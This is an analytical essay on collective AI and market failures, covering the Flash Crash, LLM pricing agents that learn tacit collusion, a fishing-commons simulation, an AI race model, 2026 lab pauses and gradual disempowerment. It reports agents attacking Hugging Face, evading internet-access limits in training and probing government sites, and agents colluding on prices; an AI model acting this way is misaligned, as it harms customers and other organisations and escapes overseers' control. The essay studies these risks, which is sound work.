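The dealers' automatic pauses were safety measures, but as in the example of the five firms, a choice that made sense for each firm hurt the group. According to the joint report, one firm's withdrawal might not matter much to the market, but a crisis can develop when many firms withdraw together. After the pauses, some dealers returned with less generous offers, and a significant number stayed out altogether. Several told the regulators that because so many prices were falling at once, they feared a cataclysmic event they had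 not yet heard about. Their withdrawal gave other firms more reason to fear the same thing.

### What ended the fall

The E-mini halt applied to everyone in that market at once. Many traders leave *stop orders*, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange's software stops trading when a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, then a little over half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price.

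The regulators credit the halt with giving buyers time to return. Prices began to rise almost as soon as trading resumed, which supports this explanation. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, suggest another possible cause of the recovery. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, so some traders were seeing out-of-date prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. This happened shortly after the halt, so the timing alone cannot show whether the halt or the labelling mattered more. Aldrich and colleagues call their observations preliminary and accept that the halt may have been necessary for the delays to clear. The regulators did not consider data delays a primary cause of the crash.

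Explanations of how the fall spread also differ. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down. If so, only buyers in the E-mini market could absorb the mutual fund's sell order. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, one of the two economists writes that the true cause is still not understood. These explanations all involve traders reacting to one another, so the broad account of a collective failure does not depend on which is correct.

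### Navinder Sarao and the search for a culprit

On the day the joint report appeared, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, and the CFTC (2015) accused him of contributing to the conditions that led to the crash.

Sarao used *spoofing*, placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. His program placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best price on offer, and moved them whenever the market moved. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, which let him buy cheaply.

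According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao ran this program for more than four hours in total on 6 May. It changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. At their height, the orders were worth $170 million to more than $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all visible offers to sell.

In the criminal case, Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* adds that he admitted manipulating the market over several years and making at least $12.8 million from it. The finding about the crash comes from a court order that Sarao agreed to in the CFTC's separate civil case. In it, he accepted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. According to the court order, this imbalance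 was connected to a loss of liquidity (offers to trade near the current price), which contributed to the crash together with other events. The court order does not quantify his share, and because he settled, the claim was not tested at trial.

In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. Prosecutors had asked her not to send him back to jail, because he had helped them identify other cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the sell-off.

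Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. The government's experts held that large orders well away from the current price can strongly affect later prices. Aldrich and colleagues tested this with the full record of visible E-mini orders and found little or no relationship between such orders and later prices. They concede that some programs may have been looking for this kind of order imbalance, which nobody can now rule out.

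Sarao also cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m., about a minute before the steepest part of the fall, so they could not have pushed prices down during those minutes. They might have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon. The dispute over his role is about that effect, which is much harder to measure.

The mutual fund, later identified as Waddell & Reed, is more likely to have been necessary for this particular crash. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings for the day sold more than 80,000 contracts, including about 35,000 sold by the fund, while investors who were building up holdings bought about 50,000. Without the fund, sales would have been about 45,000, fewer than the purchases. That calculation is too simple, since some of the buyers presumably came in only because prices had dropped, but it suggests that a slower sale might well have prevented the crash.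 Yet the fund said that it had not meant to disrupt the market, and selling shares or futures as a precaution is normal business.

Sarao, who had criminal intent, probably made little difference to the crash, while the company that may have made the most difference appears to have intended no harm. A prosecutor looking for intent and an engineer looking for the part whose removal would have prevented the crash would therefore identify different parties. Charging Sarao was reasonable because he had defrauded other traders for years, but that doesn't mean his arrest made flash crashes much less likely.

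Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the market may have been in a state where any of millions of actions could have started the fall. In their simulation, the chance of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up offers to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth. If that is right, removing one trigger leaves the danger about the same, which is how Zwetsloot and Dafoe define structural risk. Nautilus compares markets with nuclear power plants because both have many parts that affect one another in complicated ways, with little slack to stop a fault from spreading. A sudden swing in the US government bond market on 15 October 2014 also suggests that the danger outlasted the events of May 2010, though one more case in a different market is weak evidence about how common such swings are.

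### Pricing programs that learn to avoid competition

Unlike the mutual fund's program, which followed a written rule, programs that learn can develop harmful behaviour that nobody specified. Economists have studied this most closely in pricing, where the harm is that customers pay more than they would if sellers competed.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how much each choice earns in each situation. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they consistently learned to charge more than competing sellers would. If one program cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones.

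An invented example shows why this punishment works. Two sellers each earn 10 a week if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. A seller who undercuts the other earns 15 that week, a gain of 5. If two weeks of low prices follow, the seller earns 4 less in each and loses 3 overall. A program that tries both prices often enough can learn to keep its price high without any concept of collusion.

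These early programs would have been hard to use in a real business. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that they often need very long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. A large language model is already trained and accepts instructions in ordinary language, so a shop could plausibly put one in charge of prices straight away.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pricing agents of this kind in simulated markets with a few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, though no one had told them to collude. One contributing factor was their concern about starting a price war, which follows the same logic as the example above. The August 2026 version of the paper extends the result to auctions.

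Small, seemingly innocent differences in the wording of the instructions substantially affected how far prices rose. A shop owner could therefore unknowingly choose wording that hurts customers, which makes intent a poor guide for regulators. Competition law mostly punishes agreements between firms, and there was no agreement in these experiments. The sensitivity to wording also limits what the experiments show about real markets, where the effect would depend on instructions that companies have not yet written.

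*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a different way of avoiding competition. In a setup economists call Cournot competition, the agents ran firms that chose how much of several products to sell, and prices fell as total supply rose. The agents tended to divide the market between them.

Suppose two firms can each sell two products that cost nothing to produce. Each product's price is 12 minus the total quantity of it on sale. If both firms compete in both markets, each sells 4 units of each product at a price of 4 and earns 32 in total. If they instead take one product each, each firm sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36. Both firms earn more, but customers get 12 units in total instead of 16 and pay 50% more per unit.

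### Agents that exhaust a shared resource

When agents share a resource, the harm comes from their failing to cooperate, rather than from cooperating too well as in the pricing experiments. Overfishing is the standard example of this commons risk.

Piatti and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Cooperate or Collapse*, using a simulation called GovSim. In one of its three versions, five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, and the agents can then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The resource is a shared pasture in the second version and a river that the agents pollute in the third. The agents succeed if the resource lasts for 12 months.

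The five agents can take at most 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, without shrinking the stock, because the remaining 50 tons double back to 100.

| Monthly catch | When the lake runs out | Total for each agent over the year |
|---|---|---|
| All five take 10 tons | Not within the year | 120 tons |
| One takes 12, the others take 10 | Fifth month | About 57 tons for the one, 48 for each of the others |
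| All five take 12 | Third month | 32 tons |

In the table, no agent adjusts to what the others do, and when too few fish remain for everyone, the agents split the last catch in proportion to the amounts they tried to take. The agent that takes 12 tons does better than its neighbours but gets less than half of what it could have had by taking 10. Over a full year, an agent in the lake example therefore has a selfish reason for restraint, and overfishing is often just bad planning. In the case of the five firms, by contrast, each firm gained by going ahead whatever the others did.

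In the GovSim study, all but the most powerful models failed to keep the resource going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti and colleagues trace most failures to the agents' inability to work out how their choices would affect the group over time. Discussion between agents was critical to the successes. Agents also did significantly better when their instructions made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

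Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones are much better at planning, so the 54% may not hold for current systems. Better planning should help most where overuse also hurts the agent responsible, as it does in the lake. Where each agent gains by going ahead, as the five firms do, more accurate calculation will make that gain clearer to the agent.

Making agents more cooperative is not a general solution either. Discussion saves the fish because the agents that agree to catch less are the ones that benefit. Sellers that could discuss their prices would probably find it easier to keep them high, at their customers' expense. Designers have to ask whom an agreement would harm before they encourage agents to reach one.

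### From these cases to a catastrophe

The Flash Crash is good evidence that separate programs, each following a reasonable rule, can together cause unwanted damage before people understand what is happening. It is weak evidence about damage on a far larger scale, because the main indices recovered to end the day down about 3%. Even during the worst 20 minutes, over 98% of the shares traded were sold within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price.

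The market could recover partly because trades are entries in a record, which exchanges can reverse. Exchanges cancelled trades that were at least 60% away from earlier prices. Trades below that threshold stood, so a small investor who sold at half the usual price kept the loss. No one can undo a missile launch, a release of poison or a week without electricity in a hospital. A similar feedback loop between programs that control weapons, toxic chemicals or power supplies could do permanent harm as quickly as the E-mini fell.

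Recovery also depended on buyers who had their own view of what companies were worth. Once they had checked their data, they could see that Accenture was worth more than a cent. A pause helps less if nearly all participants rely on similar programs, or if there is no independent measure of the right answer.

The safeguards worked only in part. The market-wide circuit breakers, which suspend all share trading after a very large fall, did not trigger on 6 May, and regulators began to consider resetting them. Within five weeks the SEC approved a trial of new five-minute trading pauses for any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. Regulators could adjust the rules because the crash was brief and survivable, but they would not have that chance after a catastrophe that can happen only once.

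The experiments are further from catastrophe than the crash is. A handful of agents play a simple game with fixed rules, and the worst outcome is an expensive product or a depleted simulated lake. The agents cannot appeal to a regulator, bring in new participants or change the rules, all of which might help in reality. Real systems also have many more participants and connections, so they can fail in ways that a small game cannot reproduce. The results show that agents can cause collective harm without being instructed to, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this would happen outside a laboratory or how bad it would be.

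The E-mini halt was possible because the contract trades only on a single exchange, which can stop everyone at once. Individual shares traded on several exchanges and through private dealers, each with its own rules for pausing, and share prices reached their most extreme levels after the E-mini had begun to recover. The two markets differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a common halt requires someone with authority over every participant, and no one has that authority over competing AI companies in different countries.

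## The race between AI developers, 2023 to 2026

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the industry was improving its models too quickly. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had newer models by the end of the year.

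If each company moves faster than it would like because its rivals do, AI development is already a collective failure, even though no catastrophe has followed. The companies would then be like the five firms that all skipped the same tests. But some companies or governments may want to win badly enough to accept the danger, and others may blame their rivals for risks they could reduce on their own. An agreement that covered everyone would solve the problem if nobody wants the race. It would be harder to reach if some do want to race, and partly unnecessary if companies can slow down alone.

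### Two teams and a known lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

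A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, while if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. Once the leader has chosen s, the follower has two options:

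- *Let the leader win.* The leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so it can expect s(1 − e).
- *Overtake.* The follower has to make up the gap of D, so its own safety must be slightly below s − D. Its expected value is then also slightly below s − D.

Overtaking pays if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore keep first place at any safety level up to D/e. Going lower would add danger without improving its position, so it chooses

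s = D/e

or full safety if D/e is more than 1. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 0.6. The follower's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win and slightly less than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If the leader chose s = 0.6 instead, the follower could expect 0.3 from letting the leader win and nearly 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

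| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The teams can reach this point in small steps. If the leader starts at full safety, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader can then retake first place by lowering its level slightly, the follower does the same, and so on until the leader is down to 0.4.

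Both teams would prefer an agreement under which the leader wins at full safety. This would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But once the leader had committed to full safety, the follower could break the agreement, win with a safety level just under 0.8 and expect a payoff of nearly 0.8. The agreement therefore needs some way to check that the teams are keeping to it.

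### More teams and less information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means skill matters more than cutting corners. With the maximum and enmity both at 0.5, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 80% |
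| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

When capabilities are public, extra teams make the race more dangerous because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is about 0.17 with two teams and 0.08 with five. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and, if skill matters enough, a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

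Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single race with one winner, and it assumes that a unit of safety always takes as many resources as a unit of capability. Real companies sell products during the race and may lose customers if those products fail, so they have a reason to be careful even without an agreement. On the other hand, the teams in the model bear the full harm of a disaster, while a real company might disregard most of the harm to everyone else.

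### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The history of Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest public record of a company deciding how to respond to its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, called for stronger safeguards as AI capabilities became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reproduces the original wording, which "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily if its safeguards could not keep up.

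On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, call it the most significant update so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that the overall danger depends on all developers, so if one paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused could also no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

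Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in the accompanying announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place, such as security that could withstand the most capable intelligence services. An Anthropic executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

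The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still lists some commitments that depend on what the company's competitors do. These commitments apply mainly to what Anthropic calls highly capable models.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
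| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily with a delay |

The first commitment resembles the leader's behaviour in the race model, where a larger lead allows the leader to take more safety precautions. None of the three commitments requires Anthropic to delay if it is in a close race with a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in the model.

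Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe holds in the race model only in some cases. If one of two teams drops out, the other has no competitor and can take every precaution. With three teams, the effect depends on the gap between the two that remain. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team, the second is 0.05 ahead of the third, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader drops out, the winner's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If the second team were 0.3 ahead of the third, the winner's safety would instead rise to 0.6. Anthropic also assumes that the remaining companies would be less careful than it is. The model can't be used to check this assumption, because its teams differ only in capability.

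Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had broken its word. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees described the old policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some observers now consider all such company commitments worthless. This loss of trust worsens a race, because a developer has less reason to hold back in return for a promise that its rival might revise.

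Other companies' policies have similar conditions. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's view that its framework protects society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI considers other companies' behaviour when it judges how much risk its own model adds. Companies define their danger thresholds differently and often use private tests, so one company can adopt a weaker threshold and still claim to meet the same standard. This puts pressure on the others to do the same.

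### The pauses of 2026

A few months after Anthropic's policy change, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training. OpenAI first did so after a swarm of its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for its latest models. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

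In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked the decision to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. By December the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause probably did not last long.

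In July, employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*, and progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. He also thought a more capable swarm that behaved like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage, and that every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

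Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether they comply.

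Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models if they had an extra year or two.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November with principles for legislation and some measures by Anthropic itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety and security work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic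 used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Anthropic also promised not to use a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable models for the first 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's systems from extremely dangerous ones. The waits would then add up to 84 days, or to about 12 to 18 months under the law Amodei wants. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because the company could keep using the previous model for research while it waited.

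### How rivals and governments answered

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei's first essay and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little about models that improve their successors inside a company. Outlook India's later article *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man had endorsed the whole plan.

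ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. In effect, he was arguing that companies can be careful without an agreement.

President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. These responses, both quoted in Alberto's article, suggest that the two governments care a great deal about who comes first.

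Even so, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two countries agreed to talk about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and China uses "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. The White House expected the two sides to meet for the dialogue by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

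On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that work on the dialogue had begun and that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Neither government has announced talks about limiting the speed of development. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He thinks China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

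### A trap, a contest or an excuse

Anthropic describes the race as a trap in which companies would like to go more slowly but would lose their influence if they did so alone. In an earlier essay, Amodei also called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", though Quartz read the essay partly as an attempt to position his company.

A chief executive's public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of a trap, because calling for regulation carries little risk. The length of the pauses is better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have held back some work for weeks, but neither has offered to stop for as long as its rivals continue. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary. If the gap were three months, a six-week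 delay would take up half of it. The same article reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that could give up part of its lead for safety, but not all of it, would behave much as Anthropic has.

The pauses also show that AI developers are freer to stop than the five firms, each of which always lost by stopping alone. OpenAI had self-interested reasons to stop after its agents broke into another company's systems, since further attacks could drive away customers and bring lawsuits. Such reasons are strongest after an incident and may be too weak to prevent the first one. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence that a company has some freedom to slow down, because by Amodei's account it was not a response to an incident.

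It is also possible that some participants want the race. Trump's remark suggests this, as does part of Amodei's case. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants safety talks with China but also wants the United States to keep its export restrictions, a plan that would slow the race and still have the United States win it.

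In the race model, a desire to win whatever the consequences corresponds to high enmity, which makes it much harder to persuade the follower to sign an agreement. With enmity (e) at 0.5, the follower's expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.5 if it lets the leader win safely. With e at 1, the follower gets nothing whether the leader wins safely or causes a disaster, so it would sign only if the agreement gave it a share of the benefits or a chance of winning. American restrictions on exports to China could therefore have opposing effects on safety, increasing it by widening the American lead and reducing it by raising enmity. If they raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

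This explanation fits the governments better than the companies. Neither government has said it wants a slower pace, and the Global Times treated the proposal as a weapon against China. The companies have at least accepted some delay, but they may still want to win, and a company that expects to lead under new rules may support them for that reason. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects that rules for the largest developers would let those developers shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker also quotes him as saying that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the officials who would enforce it.

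The harshest interpretation is that companies use their rivals as an excuse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic kept shipping products while it called for a slower pace. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, so the 30 November announcement repeated a known fact in more flattering terms. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, but an index that many funds track was adding the stock the same day, so the essay may not have caused the rise.

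Mowshowitz makes a related argument in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good safety practices, and says this works best if Anthropic is ahead. But staying ahead pushes other companies to build more capable systems faster. Amodei concedes that leading accelerates the field and that a company in second place can still set an example. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of the benefit.

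The theory that companies use competition as an excuse is convincing for small precautions. Zuckerberg cites Meta's delay, OpenAI stopped some training without waiting for anyone, and Anthropic gave up six weeks. Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei thinks it lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. Given these examples, a company cannot credibly say that competition rules out a delay of a few weeks. The examples provide little evidence about a halt of a year or more, which none of the companies has tried.

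This makes the case for Anthropic's policy change in February look weaker, but not baseless. The company had a good argument against promising to stop regardless of what its rivals did. But it could have promised a fixed delay of a few weeks or months whenever a model approached a danger threshold, and its later behaviour suggests that such a delay would have been manageable.

### What an agreement would have to verify

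A company that agrees to slow down needs some way of knowing that its rivals are doing the same. The race model gives a rough idea of how good the checking has to be. Suppose two teams agree that the leader will win at full safety, and that if an inspector catches the follower cheating in time, both go back to racing. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the follower can expect 0.5 if it complies, nearly 0.8 if it cheats undetected and 0.2 if the inspector catches it. If q is the chance of detection, cheating does not pay as long as

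0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q ≤ 0.5

which means that q must be at least 0.5. If enmity is 0.8, the same calculation requires a detection rate of 80%, and if enmity is 1, detection has to be certain. Rivals that trust each other least need the most reliable inspections, and they are also the least likely to let inspectors in.

Outsiders currently have no way to check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research.

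Closing these gaps would require companies to register the planned dates of large training runs with an outside body. Inspectors would need records of how each company uses its computers to tell whether a run had started early or under another name. The rules would have to define which research may continue during a wait, and somebody other than the company would have to settle doubtful cases.

Embedded evaluators could help monitor an agreement on the pace of AI development. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Outsiders can therefore learn something about a company's speed, which such an agreement would have to limit. Mowshowitz writes that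 the companies have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. A White House accord in September encouraged similar arrangements, but it is voluntary.

Anterola and colleagues also want the common thresholds to come with a shared way of testing whether a model has reached them, so that evaluators at different companies measure the same things. Any company could still set itself a stricter limit. For research that AI systems carry out themselves, Anterola and colleagues suggest a threshold based on the rate of progress, which they say already covers the language used by the three main companies. They add that enforcing such a threshold would require an oversight body with the power to audit companies and impose consequences.

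Inspectors should probably keep some of their findings confidential. In most versions of the race model, publishing which team is ahead makes the race more dangerous than if no one knew. An inspector could report that a company had followed the agreed safety measures without revealing how capable its newest model was.

Even the modest incident channel between the United States and China needs rules that do not yet exist. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Both would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and assign technical staff to the task. He expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. One likely reason for a warning is an autonomous agent in one country breaking into websites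 in the other.

A channel like this depends on governments volunteering information about past events. A limit on training would require each side to detect a training run that the other wanted to hide, probably in a data centre also used for ordinary commercial work. Neither government has proposed letting the other's inspectors into its companies, and Amodei treats verification as one of the main obstacles to his third step.

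## Gradual loss of human influence over the economy and the state

Some researchers argue that if enough institutions hand work to software, people could be left with little say over the economy or the state, without an attack or any single decision that looked reckless. A bank that lets software approve loans, or a ministry that lets it draft rules, is only trying to save money and do its work well, unlike the companies in the AI race, which know they are racing. No such loss of influence has happened, so the evidence consists of reasoning, historical comparisons and a few early measurements.

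### The production web

Critch and Russell tell a fictional version in which companies hand their management to AI until the economy can run without people. It has four steps:

1. AI spreads because it is useful. Software firms sell a "management assistant" that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends better decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their own work. Goods become cheaper, life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay.
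2. Competition pushes companies to hand over control. Automated companies decide faster, and they prefer to deal with others that are equally fast. Companies that insist on human staff cannot match their prices, and almost all of them eventually automate or close.
3. People cannot agree on when to slow down, or by how much. Auditors find few records that a person can follow. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content.
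4. Production stops depending on people. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need. They have no commercial reason to protect farmland, drinking water or the air, and they begin to use them up.

By this point people depend on the automated companies for their basic needs. In the best ending, a coordinated shutdown brings decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. In the others, people fight the companies or die out before they can organise.

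The pressure in the second step grows as automation spreads. Suppose two automated companies can settle a contract in an hour, but a deal takes two days if either has to wait for a manager. The first company to automate gains little speed, because nearly all its partners still wait for managers. Once half of its partners have automated, half of its deals take an hour. In the five-firm example, by contrast, each firm gained the same amount from going ahead regardless of how many others did.

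The fourth step depends on the companies' goals as well as their self-sufficiency. The companies in the story pursue profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned to do by imitating business leaders. If the software had also learned to protect drinking water, a self-sufficient economy might be harmless. Critch and Russell compare the web to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find hard to regulate. The comparison is good evidence that an industry can resist control, but oil companies still need customers and workers, so it is weak evidence about an industry that needs neither.

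### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a more general mechanism. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and consent. If AI can make both unnecessary, these institutions may drift away from human interests even if nobody wants them to. A version of the paper appeared at a machine learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

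Companies would first replace workers with AI and then decision-makers, so most people would lose their wages and their say in what companies produce. AI systems would produce much of what people read and watch, and ideas could spread because they hold attention, even if they harm the people who adopt them. The state would need fewer officials and would depend less on taxing ordinary people's work.

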